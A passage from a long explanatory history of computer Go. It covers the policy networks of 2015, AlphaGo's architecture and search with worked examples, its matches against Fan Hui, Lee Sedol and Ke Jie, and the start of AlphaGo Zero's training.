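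By early 2016 a version with search, running on 44 graphics processors, held a stable 5-dan rank on KGS. Tian and Zhu judged it on a par with Zen, DolBaram and Crazy Stone. In January it finished third behind Zen and DolBaram in the *Hundred and nineteenth KGS Computer Go Tournament* (2016), after running out of time in a game it was winning against Zen. Aya, which also used a 12-layer network by then, came fifth of eight, so a policy network alone did not put a program among the leaders.

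### What the policy networks lacked

A policy network ranks the available moves but does not estimate who is ahead, because its probabilities add up to 1 whether the position is winning or hopeless. Clark and Storkey's network had not learned when to pass, so they made it pass whenever its opponent did. To decide whether to resign, the Darkforest program played 1,000 simulated games (rollouts) from the final position and gave up if it lost all of them by at least ten points.

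Adding search did not close this gap, because the search still evaluated positions with rollouts, which had the weaknesses that held back earlier Monte Carlo programs. Tian (2016) explains in *A simple analysis of AlphaGo* that Darkforest had no value network to estimate the winner directly from the position. In December 2015, Darkforest was still using rollout rules from Pachi.

Hideki Kato of the Zen team wrote on a computer Go mailing list, in the thread *Game Over* (2016), that he had once imagined value networks but "didn't think such value networks can be trained in practice". In a Japanese article on deep learning in computer Go, Ito and Muramatsu (2016) say that the move-prediction papers foreshadowed AlphaGo and that the surprise was its ability to evaluate positions. AlphaGo's policy network was of a familiar kind. It had 13 layers and was trained on 30 million KGS positions, as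 Silver and colleagues report.

The networks also blundered in tactical fights. Training gives an ordinary move as much weight as one that decides the game, so a network can predict most moves correctly and still miss the one that saves a large group. Darkforest sometimes failed to make two eyes for a group that needed them, or lost a race to capture. It occasionally lost stones in ladders too, which Tian and Zhu attribute to the rarity of ladders in real games. They added a separate search to handle ladders. Maddison and colleagues had earlier given their network an input plane marking every move that would start a successful ladder.

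Search corrected only some of these errors. Darkforest's search considered only the network's top three to five moves. This limit made the program stronger on average, but when a position required an unusual move that the network had ranked lower, no number of rollouts could find it.

### The best conventional programs in 2015

Darkforest had drawn level with programs that were themselves making little visible progress. After Cho Chikun beat Crazy Stone at three stones and lost to DolBaram at four in March 2015, the year's other results at computer-go.info were no better for the programs:

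- Zen beat the 6-dan amateur Wen-Chih Chen 2–1 in even games. At the same event it lost twice to the 6-dan professional Ping-Chiang Chou with four stones, then won with five.
- In the autumn Zen lost 3–1 in even games to the amateur Franz-Josef Dickhut, by the same score as Crazy Stone the year before.
- In November the 7-dan professional Lian Xiao beat DolBaram at four stones and again at five, and lost at six.

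By Wedd's conversion rules, DolBaram played at between about 3 and 4 dan against Lian, well below the level its win over Cho had suggested. Three games are weak evidence of a decline, but nothing in these results suggested that a program was about to beat a professional without a handicap. AlphaGo had already done so in October, but DeepMind did not announce it until 27 January 2016.

One day after that announcement, an experimental version of Zen called Zen19X became the first program to reach 7 dan publicly on KGS. Zen had been the annual KGS computer champion every year since 2011, according to *Computer Go Tournaments on KGS*, but it had not been promoted since March 2012, when it reached 6 dan in fast games, which suit programs. The player yoyoma (2012) reported both promotions in the forum thread *Computers reach 6d on KGS*.

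Another contributor, Uberdude, at first doubted the rank because most of Zen19X's games were handicap games against low-dan players and only one was an even game against a 7 dan. Three days later, Zen19X beat two players at each of 6, 7 and 8 dan, and Uberdude found the rank more believable. One of the 8-dan accounts belonged to the European professional Pavol Lisý, although Zen19X had the advantage of no komi in that game. The program ran on a single server with two processors.

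On 7 February Zen, running on similar hardware, won a four-stone game against the 8-dan professional Atsushi Ida, but programs had been playing top professionals at that handicap since 2012. According to the thread *Zen19K 8d* (2016), a later version held 8 dan on KGS by August 2016, and its programmers had added a value network.

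## The program that beat Fan Hui in October 2015

In 2015 AlphaGo's rivals could propose good moves but still judged who was ahead by playing simulated games to the end. AlphaGo also had a neural network for judging positions. Silver and colleagues explained in *Nature* in January 2016 how they trained four components and combined three of them in a tree search.

| Component | Training material | Measured result | Job during a game |
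|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised policy network | About 30 million positions from human games | Predicts 57.0% of human moves | Suggests moves to search |
| Rollout policy | 8 million human moves | Predicts 24.2% of human moves | Plays simulated games to the end |
| Self-play policy network | About 1.3 million games against its earlier versions | Beats the supervised network in more than 80% of games | None |
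| Value network | 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game | Alone, gives stronger play than rollouts alone | Estimates who will win |

### Learning from human games

The supervised policy network closely resembled the networks of 2014. It had 13 layers, most with 192 filters, and turned 48 input planes into a probability for every legal move. Igami (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation*, traces the training positions to 160,000 games between players ranked 6 to 9 dan. He calls the players professionals, but the ranks are from the KGS server, where strong amateurs also hold them. At nearly 190 moves per game, the games yielded 30 million positions, and the team kept about a million of these for testing.

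The network predicted the human move in 57.0% of the test positions. *AlphaGo*, DeepMind's public announcement (Silver and Hassabis, 2016), compared this with a previous record of 44%, set by Clark and Storkey. Maddison and colleagues, whose group overlapped with the AlphaGo team, had already reached 55.2% in 2014, and the *Nature* paper limits its comparison to "other research groups". Facebook's Darkforest also reached 57%, though on different test games, so AlphaGo had no clear lead in predicting moves.

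The network took 3 milliseconds to choose a move. A rollout of 200 moves would have taken 0.6 seconds, far too long for a search that needs thousands of them, so the team trained a much simpler policy for rollouts. It gave a weight to each of many small patterns, added up the weights of the patterns that matched a point, and converted the totals into probabilities. This policy predicted only 24.2% of human moves but chose a move in 2 microseconds, 1,500 times faster than the network. Using it, each of the program's search threads could play about 1,000 complete games a second.

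### Improving the policy through self-play

A network that imitates people learns to choose popular moves, which do not always win. The team copied the supervised network and trained the copy on the results of its own games, a form of reinforcement learning. *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2017) describes the procedure. In each round, the current network played 128 games against an opponent picked at random from a pool, which at first held only the supervised network. Every 500 rounds, a copy of the current network joined the pool. If the network had played only against its latest version, it might have learned tricks that worked only against that version.

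The training rule for each move in a game was

change in weights ∝ z × gradient of log p

Here p is the probability the network gave to the move it played, and z is +1 if it won the game and −1 if it lost. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises log p fastest. After a win, every move the network had played became slightly more likely in similar positions, and after a loss slightly less likely.

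This rule rewards blunders in games the network happened to win. Over many games the errors tend to cancel out, because blunders are more common in losses. In a second training run, the team replaced z with z − v, where v is the value network's estimate of the result from that position. A win from a position rated +0.8 then counts for only 0.2, while a loss counts for −1.8, so unexpected results have the most influence. Wu and colleagues say this slightly improved the policy.

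A full run had 10,000 rounds, or 1.28 million games. *Learning to Play* gives a training time of one day for this run and three weeks for the supervised network. *AlphaGo tutorial slides* give one week for the run and four weeks for the supervised network, both on 50 graphics processors.

The resulting network beat the supervised one in more than 80% of games, a gain of about 240 Elo points. Without any search, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, which ran 100,000 rollouts per move and was ranked 2 dan on KGS. According to the slides, the network itself played at about amateur 3 dan level.

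Wu and colleagues and *Learning to Play* both contrast this 85% with 11% for AlphaGo's supervised network, which makes self-play look far more powerful than it was. But the *Nature* paper gives 11% as the previous best result from supervised learning, and the figure matches the score of Maddison and colleagues' 2014 network. By late 2015, Darkforest's best network, trained without self-play, was winning 73% of its games against Pachi at the same number of rollouts.

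### A network that judges positions

One way to judge a position is to have a strong policy play both sides from there many times and count the wins. With the self-play policy, 100 such games of 150 moves each would take 45 seconds at 3 milliseconds per move. The value network estimates the average result of such games in a single pass. It resembles the policy networks but has an extra input plane for the side to move, and it outputs a single number between −1 (a certain loss for that side) and +1 (a certain win).

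The team trained the network on positions paired with the results of the games they came from, adjusting the weights to reduce the squared difference between the output and the result. If the side to move wins three out of four games from a kind of position, the output with the smallest average squared error is 0.75 − 0.25, or +0.5.

Human games were poor training data for the value network, which predicts the winner from a position. The 30 million KGS positions came from only 160,000 games. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same winner, so a network can do well on this data by memorizing each game's result, which doesn't help it evaluate new games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) attributes this overfitting to the strong correlation between successive positions. Policy networks overfit less because the next move usually changes from one position to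 the next.

The team therefore had the self-play policy network play 30 million games against itself and took one position from each. This gave the value network about 190 times as many separate results as the KGS games had. Training went through 50 million batches of 32 positions, enough to use each position about 53 times, and took a week on 50 graphics processors.

### One search, step by step

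During a game, AlphaGo stored three numbers for every move in its search tree: the probability P from the supervised policy network, the number of visits N, and the average value Q of the simulations that had passed through the move. At each position in the tree, it followed the move with the highest value of

score = Q + c × P × √T / (1 + N)

where T is the total number of visits to all the moves from that position and c is a constant, which the team set to 5. The second term is a bonus that is large for moves the policy network favours and shrinks as the program visits them.

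Suppose Black is to move and the program has run 16 simulations. The table shows three moves. The other legal moves share the remaining probability and are ignored for simplicity.

| Move | Probability P | Visits after 16 simulations | Average value after 16 simulations | Score, simulation 17 | Score, simulation 18 | Score, simulation 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 9 | +0.10 | 1.10 | 1.13 | 1.12 |
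| B | 0.30 | 6 | +0.30 | 1.16 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.05 | 1 | +0.20 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

For simulation 17, move A has a bonus of 5 × 0.50 × 4 / 10, or 1.00, and B has 5 × 0.30 × 4 / 7, or 0.86. B's average is higher than A's by more than the difference in bonuses, so the program follows B. It then chooses White's reply by the same rule, with the values reversed because a good result for White is a bad one for Black. Suppose this reply leads to a position at the edge of the tree, with no stored moves beyond it.

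The program now judges that position in two ways. The value network gives an estimate v, and the rollout policy plays one game to the end with result z. The two combine as

V = (1 − λ)v + λz

with λ set to 0.5, so each counts for half. If the value network gives Black +0.2, equivalent to a 60% chance of winning, but Black loses the rollout, then V is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × (−1), or −0.4. The program adds this result to the record of every move on the path. B's average falls from 0.30 to (6 × 0.30 − 0.40) / 7, or 0.20, and it now has seven visits.

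A therefore has the highest score for simulation 18. Suppose this time the value network gives +0.3 and Black wins the rollout, so V is +0.65 and A's average rises to about 0.16. A again has the highest score for simulation 19. C's score rises slowly because T grows while C's visit count stays the same, so the program will eventually try C again.

The policy network influences the search most at the start. After 10,000 simulations, a move with a probability of 0.5 and 6,000 visits has a bonus of only 0.04, so the averages largely decide where the search goes. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, as earlier programs did. This guards against choosing a move whose high average comes from a few lucky simulations.

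The program adds legal moves to a position at the edge of the tree only after simulations have reached that position a certain number of times. It then uses the policy network to assign those moves probabilities. The number of visits required depends on how much work is waiting for the graphics processors. Many threads search the same tree at once, and each temporarily records a loss along its path so that the others search different paths.

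*Learning to Play* notes that earlier programs set their exploration constants below 0.75 or near zero, and concludes that AlphaGo explored much more. These constants are hard to compare, because AlphaGo multiplies its constant of 5 by the probability the policy gives each move. For a move with a probability of 1%, the product is 0.05. AlphaGo's search was highly selective overall, and Silver and Hassabis say that Deep Blue examined thousands of times more positions in its chess games.

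The program gave rollouts and the value network equal weight throughout the game. *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) calls a constant weight "clearly a sub-optimal choice". When the team later tuned the weight automatically, the best formula relied more on the value network in the opening, weighted the two almost equally around move 150, and relied more on rollouts near the end. This makes sense because a rollout has fewer chances to go wrong when few moves remain.

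### Why the weaker policy guided the search

AlphaGo's search took its move probabilities from the supervised network, although the self-play network was a much stronger player. Silver and colleagues found that the program played better this way, and suggested that the supervised network had learned a wider range of promising moves from human games. Self-play had trained the other network to find a single best move. Igami wrongly says that the search used the self-play network.

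Such a narrow policy could hurt because the selection rule is slow to try moves that the policy considers unlikely. Suppose that the best move looks unpromising at first, that the search counts its value as zero until it is tried, and that every visit so far has gone to a favourite with an average value of +0.10. If the supervised policy gives the favourite a probability of 0.50 and the better move 0.05, the search first tries the better move after 11 simulations. If a self-play policy gives them 0.95 and 0.001, it takes about 1,800 simulations. This delay occurs at every position in the tree where the policy is wrong.

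A network that plays without search gains nothing from giving its second choice a reasonable probability. In a search, that probability helps the program recover when its first choice is a mistake. This explanation is plausible, but the probabilities in the example are invented. *Learning to Play* still calls the result surprising and asks for more research.

The value network, by contrast, performed better when the team trained it on games by the self-play policy than on games by the supervised one. A value network has to estimate who will win if both sides play well, and games between stronger players are better evidence of that.

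### What AlphaGo inherited and what was new

The tree search, the rollouts, the methods for running many threads at once and the small patterns in the rollout policy all came from earlier Go programs. The rollout policy also kept a table of recent successful replies. Learning by self-play was even older, and Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon had used it to reach world-class play in the 1990s.

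AlphaGo also left out some standard techniques. It omitted RAVE, which had given MoGo quick early estimates, because the policy network's probabilities were a better guide. It had no opening book and no dynamic komi, which shifts the target score during a game so that a program far ahead or behind keeps choosing strong moves. It also did not limit the search to a fixed number of top choices, as Darkforest did, so the search could still visit a move with a very low probability if it ran long enough.

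Igami considers the policy network and the value network the most novel parts. The value network has the stronger claim to novelty, since two teams had published deep policy networks in 2014. Others had tried to evaluate Go positions with neural networks before, including Markus Enzenberger in his program NeuroGo. Wu and colleagues also mention an earlier five-layer network that predicted which player would end up owning each point. None of these led to a program near professional strength. In 2002 the computer scientist Martin Müller had written that nobody would ever find a simple yet reasonable evaluation function for Go. AlphaGo's evaluation function was not simple, as it had millions of weights and was trained on 30 million games.

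Julian Schrittwieser, who co-wrote the paper with Silver and others, wrote on his blog that the two networks caused the huge increase in strength and that training them was the main difficulty.

Some knowledge of Go still came from the programmers. Beyond the stones themselves, the 48 input planes gave the networks facts such as:

- how many turns ago each stone was played
- how many liberties each group has, and how many it would have after a move
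- how many stones a move would capture, or expose to capture
- whether a move would start or escape a successful ladder
- whether a move would fill one of the player's own eyes.

With only the stones and the move history as input, the policy network's accuracy fell from 57.0% to 55.7%. Even this small drop may have mattered, because Silver and colleagues found that small gains in accuracy produced large gains in playing strength. The ladder planes gave the network directly calculated information about ladders, which Darkforest's network had sometimes got wrong.

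The value network's estimates were also based on a komi of 7½ points, because the self-play games had used it. Wu and colleagues point out that the network would be slightly less accurate under the 6½-point komi common on some servers, and that training a new network for each komi would be expensive.

### The match in London

Fan Hui was a 2-dan professional who had been European champion three times in a row. In August 2009, he had beaten the Go program MoGo 2–1 on a 9-by-9 board. DeepMind invited him to its London office, where he played AlphaGo behind closed doors from 5 to 9 October 2015.

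AlphaGo and Fan Hui played five formal games without a handicap, and AlphaGo won all five. According to the list at computer-go.info, each player had one hour, followed by 30 seconds per move. They also played five faster, informal games, of which Fan Hui won two. No program had previously beaten a professional in an even game on the full board.

AlphaGo ran on a cluster with 1,202 ordinary processors. *Learning to Play* lists 176 graphics processors for this version, while computer-go.info lists 48, probably a mix-up with the single-machine version's 48 ordinary processors.

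The 5–0 formal score alone is good evidence that AlphaGo was the stronger player, since an evenly matched player would win all five games only about 3% of the time. It is weaker evidence of how much stronger AlphaGo was. Including the informal games, AlphaGo won eight out of ten, which corresponds to a lead of about 240 Elo points, but this estimate has a wide margin of error and combines games played under different time limits.

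Beating Fan Hui did not require an enormous advance on earlier programs. Under Wedd's conversion rules, Fan Hui's rank of 2-dan professional is equivalent to amateur 6⅔ dan, less than a grade above the rough estimate for the best programs in March 2015. European ratings suggest a larger step. Fan Hui was rated 2,759, about two grades above Franz-Josef Dickhut, the amateur who beat Zen 3–1 that autumn.

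AlphaGo's games against other programs were more lopsided. Running on a single machine, it won 499 of 500 games against the leading programs, according to Silver and Hassabis. It also beat them after giving them four handicap stones. If those programs were about 6 dan, Wedd's rules would put AlphaGo at 9½ dan or higher, roughly level with the best professionals. That estimate is probably too high, because AlphaGo's opponents all relied on rollouts and had many of the same weaknesses. AlphaGo could therefore beat them by a margin that it might not have managed against a human of similar rank.

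### The announcement and first reactions

DeepMind kept the match secret for more than three months and announced it on 27 January 2016, together with the *Nature* paper.

The next day, Conn (2016) collected comments from AI researchers in *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. Francesca Rossi of IBM said that researchers had expected programs to master Go eventually, but not this soon. She thought the methods were general enough to work outside games.

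Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, was impressed but unsure how to compare the match with Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov. Kasparov was world champion, while the best Go players were considerably stronger than Fan Hui. But Fan Hui had not won any of the formal games, the only ones DeepMind's announcement mentioned, so Russell could not confidently predict that human supremacy would last much longer. Fan Hui did win two informal games, which weakens this argument a little, though those were played faster.

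The AI researcher Bart Selman thought AlphaGo advanced AI methods more than Deep Blue had, although Deep Blue had the better result. He called AlphaGo the first clear hybrid of deep learning and search. Maddison and colleagues' program and Darkforest had combined the two earlier, but without a value network. Selman thought superhuman play was now quite likely within reach.

The announcement also named AlphaGo's next opponent, Lee Sedol, whom Silver and Hassabis called the top player of the past decade. The match would take place in Seoul in March. Lee said he was "confident" that he could win.

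## The matches against Lee Sedol and Ke Jie, 2016 and 2017

Lee Sedol at first predicted he would beat AlphaGo in a landslide. He had won 18 international titles, and a few weeks before the match he won the Myungin, a major Korean championship. Fan Hui, AlphaGo's earlier opponent, had ranked about 633rd in the world. Go experts who studied Fan's games against AlphaGo found errors in the program's play, mainly moves that neglected the board as a whole. Jonathan Schaeffer compared the program to an inexperienced child prodigy and expected Lee to win. Hajin Lee, a professional player and secretary-general of the International Go Federation, thought the chances were equal.

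These forecasts were reasonable for the version that played in October. Its estimated lead of 240 Elo points over Fan Hui was worth roughly one stone at professional level. By Wedd's rules, a 9-dan professional like Lee is 2⅓ stones stronger than a 2-dan like Fan, so the October version would probably have been the underdog against Lee. But DeepMind had kept working on the program for five months, and nobody outside the company knew how much it had improved.

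### What changed before Seoul

DeepMind enlarged both the policy network and the value network, and trained the value network on better games. In 2015 the training games had come from the self-play policy network, which chose its moves without search. For the new version, the complete program, including its search, played fast games against itself. The team trained a new value network on the results, put it into the program and repeated the process several times.

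The program also ran on tensor processing units (TPUs), chips Google had designed for neural networks, instead of graphics processors. The TPUs let it evaluate positions faster during a game. In DeepMind's own tests, the new version could give the October version a three-stone handicap, according to Okun's report on a talk David Silver gave in May 2017.

### Five games with Lee Sedol

The match against Lee Sedol took place at a hotel in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016. *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, by DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis (2016), specified Chinese rules with a komi of 7½ points. Each player had two hours, followed by three 60-second overtime periods, and all five games were to be played whatever the score. Every game ended in a resignation.

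| Game | Date | AlphaGo's colour | Winner | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 March | White | AlphaGo | 186 |
| 2 | 10 March | Black | AlphaGo | 211 |
| 3 | 12 March | White | AlphaGo | 176 |
| 4 | 13 March | Black | Lee | 180 |
| 5 | 15 March | White | AlphaGo | 280 |

Lee's seventh move in the first game was so odd that the commentator David Ormerod took it for a test of AlphaGo's opening play. AlphaGo answered it accurately.

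Move 37 of the second game became the most famous of the match. AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above a stone of Lee's on the fourth. Players call this a shoulder hit and usually avoided it so far from the edge because it lets the opponent take a lot of territory underneath. Lee spent more than 12 minutes on his reply.

Google DeepMind says move 37 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) explains that this estimate comes from the policy network that imitated human players. It therefore estimates how often a strong player on the KGS server would choose the move, not how often AlphaGo would. Many legal moves in any position are about as unlikely because they are terrible, but move 37 was remarkable because AlphaGo's search chose it despite the low estimate.

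A search can overrule the policy network in this way if it runs long enough. If the network's favourite move has a probability of 0.50 and an average value of +0.10, and untried moves count as zero, the October version's selection rule first tries a move with a probability of 0.0001 after about 50,000 simulations. If the result is good, the move's high average makes the search return to it immediately. Okun gives the Seoul version's speed as 100,000 moves a second, so this delay would be short for a move that AlphaGo could play next.

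The professional An Younggil called move 37 "rare and intriguing", but he also praised Lee's answer and thought the lead changed hands several times before the endgame.

In the third game Lee attacked from the start and later began a complicated ko fight, in which the players repeatedly recapture the same point and make threats elsewhere in between. No such fight had arisen in the first two games, and some players had wondered whether AlphaGo could handle one. It won comfortably. An and Ormerod wrote afterwards that AlphaGo was stronger than any known human player.

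### Move 78 and AlphaGo's only loss

The next day Lee took territory along the edges, let AlphaGo build up strength in the centre, and then invaded. He wanted the whole game to depend on one fight, because AlphaGo had been so good at collecting small advantages. By move 76 commentators thought he was losing. Move 78, a wedge between AlphaGo's stones in the centre, turned the game around. Gu Li, a 9-dan professional and former world champion, had not expected it.

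Ormerod blamed a known weakness of Monte Carlo tree search, which can discard a line of play that looks unpromising but matters. AlphaGo delayed unlikely moves rather than discarding them, but the delay could have had much the same effect. Before Lee played move 78, it was only one possible reply some way down the tree. Each position there received a small share of the simulations, so a delay of 50,000 simulations was much more serious.

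That explains at most half of the failure, because AlphaGo also misjudged positions that it had plenty of time to examine. Once move 78 was on the board, AlphaGo could search the new position directly, yet it replied badly at move 79 and still estimated its chance of winning at 70%. The estimate did not drop sharply until move 87.

From move 87 to move 101, AlphaGo played a series of very bad moves, which Ormerod considered typical of Monte Carlo programs. Such programs probably play this way because they treat a narrow loss and a heavy one as equally bad. When behind, they may play a threat that works only if the opponent misses an obvious answer, even though it loses points if the opponent answers correctly. AlphaGo resigned when its estimate of its chance of winning fell below 20%.

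New Atlas' *Google's AI beats world's top-ranking Go player* reports that Hassabis later called the problem a "gap in the knowledge of AlphaGo". The team spent the following year changing the system to close it. AlphaGo also played millions more games against itself, but the team said self-play alone would not reveal its weaknesses. This makes sense because both sides share the same blind spots, so neither is likely to steer towards a position that both misjudge.

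Lee had won with White and asked to take Black in the last game because he thought it would make a win more valuable. AlphaGo made mistakes again, between moves 48 and 58. The commentator Michael Redmond, a 9-dan professional, suspected that it had missed the "tombstone squeeze", a capturing sequence that human players learn to recognise on sight but that otherwise requires reading many moves ahead. This time AlphaGo recovered and won a close game.

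### Master learns from AlphaGo's own games

The next version is known as Master, after the name it used online. Silver described it in his talk in Wuzhen, China, during the match against Ke Jie. AlphaGo had become so strong that its own games were the best training data available, so the team trained both of Master's networks on games by earlier versions. Human games still influenced Master indirectly, since the first AlphaGo networks had learned from them.

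According to forum notes on the talk, passed on by pookpooi in *DeepMind reveals latest AlphaGo's shocking strength graph*, the team trained the policy network to choose the same moves as the whole program, and revised the value network in a similar way. If the policy network gives a move a probability of 5%, but the search settles on it after thousands of simulations, training raises the network's probability for that move in similar positions. The next search begins with better suggestions and can look further ahead, so its choices make better training data. The team repeated this cycle many times, and it took weeks, whereas earlier training had taken months.

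Master ran on a single machine and needed a tenth of the Seoul version's computing power, according to a press release from the 2017 Future of Go Summit in Wuzhen. Okun reports that Master could give the Seoul version a three-stone handicap.

These handicaps are not a reliable measure of strength. The October version's handicap wins over other programs put it at about 9½ dan under Wedd's rules, and two further gaps of three stones would place Master at 14½ dan. Labelle quotes a common guess that a perfect player would be only about 12 dan. Silver warned that handicaps between versions of AlphaGo might not carry over to games against people. Professionals at the summit suggested that this is because AlphaGo tends to play slackly when it is ahead, so a version that starts with a three-stone lead may give much of it away.

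### Sixty wins online

On 29 December 2016 an unknown player called Magister began beating professionals on the Go server Tygem. It changed its name to Master the next day and later moved to another server, FoxGo. It played about ten games a day with hardly a break, so many people suspected it was a program. Gu Li offered 100,000 yuan, about $14,400, to the first person to beat it. After the 59th win, Aja Huang of DeepMind revealed that he was entering the moves, and by 4 January Master had won all 60 games.

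Master's opponents included most of the world's best players. Park Junghwan of South Korea lost to it five times and Ke Jie three times. One of its 60 wins was on time. Huang and Fan Hui later disclosed that Master's operator had twice entered a move other than the one AlphaGo chose, and Master still won those games.

The games were very fast. In the first 30, players had 20 or 30 seconds per move from the start, with a few extra periods. In nearly all the others, they had one minute of thinking time before similar limits applied. DeepMind allowed 60 seconds per move for Nie Weiping, who was 64. Fast games generally favour programs because people overlook more under time pressure, although Fan Hui's two wins against AlphaGo in 2015 came in fast games.

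### The match in Wuzhen

Ke Jie, then 19, had led the world rankings since late 2014. According to Synced (2017), he had declared after Lee's defeat that he would never lose to AI. The night before his own match, he wrote that its three games would be his last against an AI.

In the first game, on 23 May 2017, Ke opened with a stone on the 3-3 point, close to the corner. Hassabis and Silver (2017) note in *AlphaGo's next move* that human players rarely opened this way but AlphaGo often took that point. Ke lost by half a point. An hour into the second game, on 25 May, Hassabis wrote that Ke was playing perfectly by AlphaGo's evaluation, but Ke resigned after 155 moves. He resigned the third game on 27 May after 209 moves, with about an hour and a half left on AlphaGo's clock.

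AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning, not the number of points it won by, as Hassabis explained in VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017). It would choose a move with a 99% chance of winning by 1½ points over one with an 80% chance of winning by 20. When ahead, it would therefore give up points to remove risks, so its half-point win over Ke, the smallest possible margin, does not mean that Ke nearly won.

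A narrow margin is equally poor evidence that AlphaGo was in control throughout, because a hard-fought game can also end that way. The final score cannot distinguish the two cases, though the program's estimates during the game might. In the second game in Seoul, for example, commentators could not tell who was ahead after the halfway point, while AlphaGo's estimate already strongly favoured a win. Of the online games that were counted, Master won two by half a point and none by more than 7½. These margins are also poor evidence, because players usually resign when they are far behind, so only fairly close games are counted.

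On 26 May, five leading Chinese professionals played AlphaGo as a team, consulting on moves, and lost. A group can catch an individual's oversights, so their loss suggests that AlphaGo was not winning only because its opponents made careless mistakes. In a Pair Go game the same day, two professionals each played with AlphaGo as a partner.

Hassabis and Silver announced on 27 May 2017 that AlphaGo would play no more matches. As a farewell, DeepMind published 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself, and the 9-dan professional Shi Yue said they looked like games "from far in the future". DeepMind already had a stronger program, AlphaGo Zero. *Nature* had received the paper on it on 7 April, more than six weeks before Ke's first game.

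### When did a program pass the best human?

Observers gave different dates for when computers surpassed humans at Go. In March 2016, with Lee trailing 3–1, Scientific American wrote that computers had "bettered people" at the game. In May 2017, The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer beats Chinese champion in game of Go* reported only that AlphaGo "might have finally surpassed human abilities".

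Three or five games are too few to settle the question on their own. The second column below gives the chance that a program exactly as strong as its opponents would do at least as well. The third gives the lowest true win rate at which a result at least this good would happen one time in twenty. Both calculations assume the games are independent.

| AlphaGo's record | Chance if evenly matched | Lowest plausible win rate |
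|---|---|---|
| 4–1 against Lee | 19% | 34% |
| 3–0 against Ke in Wuzhen | 12.5% | 37% |
| 6–0 against Ke, including online games | 1.6% | 61% |
| 60–0 online | About 1 in 10¹⁸ | 95% |

AlphaGo was probably stronger than Lee, but the match result doesn't rule out that Lee was the better player. Someone who initially considered every win rate from 0% to 100% equally plausible would, after a 4–1 result, put the chance that AlphaGo was stronger at 89%. That estimate applies only to Lee, and Ke was already ranked above him. Lee may also have been learning how to play AlphaGo during the match. After the fourth game, the Korean professional Song Taegon thought Lee could now read AlphaGo better, and the fifth game was close, but two games are too few to tell whether Lee would have caught up in a longer match.

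Grace dates superhuman play to 2017 by a different route. She points out that beating Ke in one short match does not prove that AlphaGo was the better player overall, but that AlphaGo Zero later won 89 of 100 games against the version that beat him. Odds multiply under the Elo formula, so AlphaGo Zero would be Ke's equal even if that version had only an 11% win rate against him. Its odds of 11 to 89 against Ke would cancel out AlphaGo Zero's odds of 89 to 11 against it. A program with an 11% win rate would win three games in a row about once in 750 tries, so it is very easy to accept Grace's condition that the version was at least that strong. The argument assumes that strength is transitive, which AlphaGo's own development versions had shown is not always true.

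The online games make this indirect argument unnecessary. A 95% win rate means a lead of more than 500 Elo points over the average opponent, and those opponents included most of the world's elite. The best objection is that the 60 games were fast and so are weak evidence about slow ones, but Ke then lost three slow games to the same version. Early January 2017 is the best single date for when a program had demonstrably passed the best humans. A program may well have passed them by March 2016, but too few games were played then to be sure.

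All these results come from players who had little chance to study their opponent. According to computer-go.info, someone who keeps playing the same program can improve their results by nine stones or more. Apart from Fan Hui, nobody played more than six public one-on-one games against AlphaGo, so no outsider could probe it for weaknesses as Gailly had done with HandTalk.

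## AlphaGo Zero learns without human games, 2017

Master learned to match its own search, but its training started from human games, and it still used rollouts and the hand-designed input planes of 2015. In October 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described AlphaGo Zero, which used none of the three, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The program started with random weights, learned only from games against itself, and became the strongest version of AlphaGo.

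### One network with two outputs

AlphaGo Zero's network takes 17 input planes instead of 48. Eight planes mark the stones of the player to move in the current position and the seven before it, and eight more mark the opponent's. The last plane marks whether Black or White is to play. The network needs the earlier positions because of the ko rule, and it needs the colour because White receives komi.

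One network with two output branches replaces the separate policy and value networks. The first branch gives a probability for each of 362 moves (the 361 points and a pass), and the second gives a value v from −1 to +1, as the value network did.

The shared layers form a residual network, a design from image recognition. In an ordinary deep network, each layer passes on only its own output. A residual block takes an input x, runs it through two convolutional layers to get F(x), and passes on x + F(x). The layers therefore only have to learn a correction to the input, which makes very deep networks easier to train. AlphaGo Zero's smaller network had 39 layers before the branches, and its larger one had 79. In DeepMind's tests, the new design accounted for a large share of the gain in strength.

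### One position through the loop

In each training cycle, the best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself. It runs 1,600 simulations for each move, which takes about 0.4 seconds. The tree search selects moves by the same formula as in 2015. For every position, the program saves the share of simulations that went to each move, written π, and adds the winner, z, when the game ends.

Meanwhile, the training process draws random batches of 2,048 positions from the latest 500,000 games and adjusts a copy of the network to match the saved data. After every 1,000 batches, the new network plays 400 games against the current best and replaces it if it wins more than 55% of them. A network of equal strength would pass this test about 2% of the time.

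Suppose Black is to play move 21 of a training game, and only three moves are worth considering. The network rates Black slightly ahead (v = +0.10) and assigns the highest probability to move A. But during the search, the positions after A average +0.05 and those after B average +0.15, so most of the simulations go to B.

| Move | Network's probability p | Simulations | Search's probability π | π − p |
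|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 400 | 0.25 | −0.35 |
| B | 0.30 | 1,120 | 0.70 | +0.40 |
| C | 0.10 | 80 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

For the first 30 moves of a training game, the program picks its move at random according to π, which keeps the games varied. After that it always plays the move with the most simulations. Suppose it plays B here and Black eventually loses, so z = −1. Training then tries to reduce the quantity

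loss = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term measures how wrong the value was. Here it is (−1 − 0.10)², or 1.21.

The second term compares the two sets of probabilities. It multiplies each of the search's probabilities by the natural logarithm of the network's probability for the same move, adds the results and reverses the sign. For the three moves this gives 0.13 + 0.84 + 0.12, or 1.09. It would fall to its minimum of 0.75 if the network's probabilities matched the search's.

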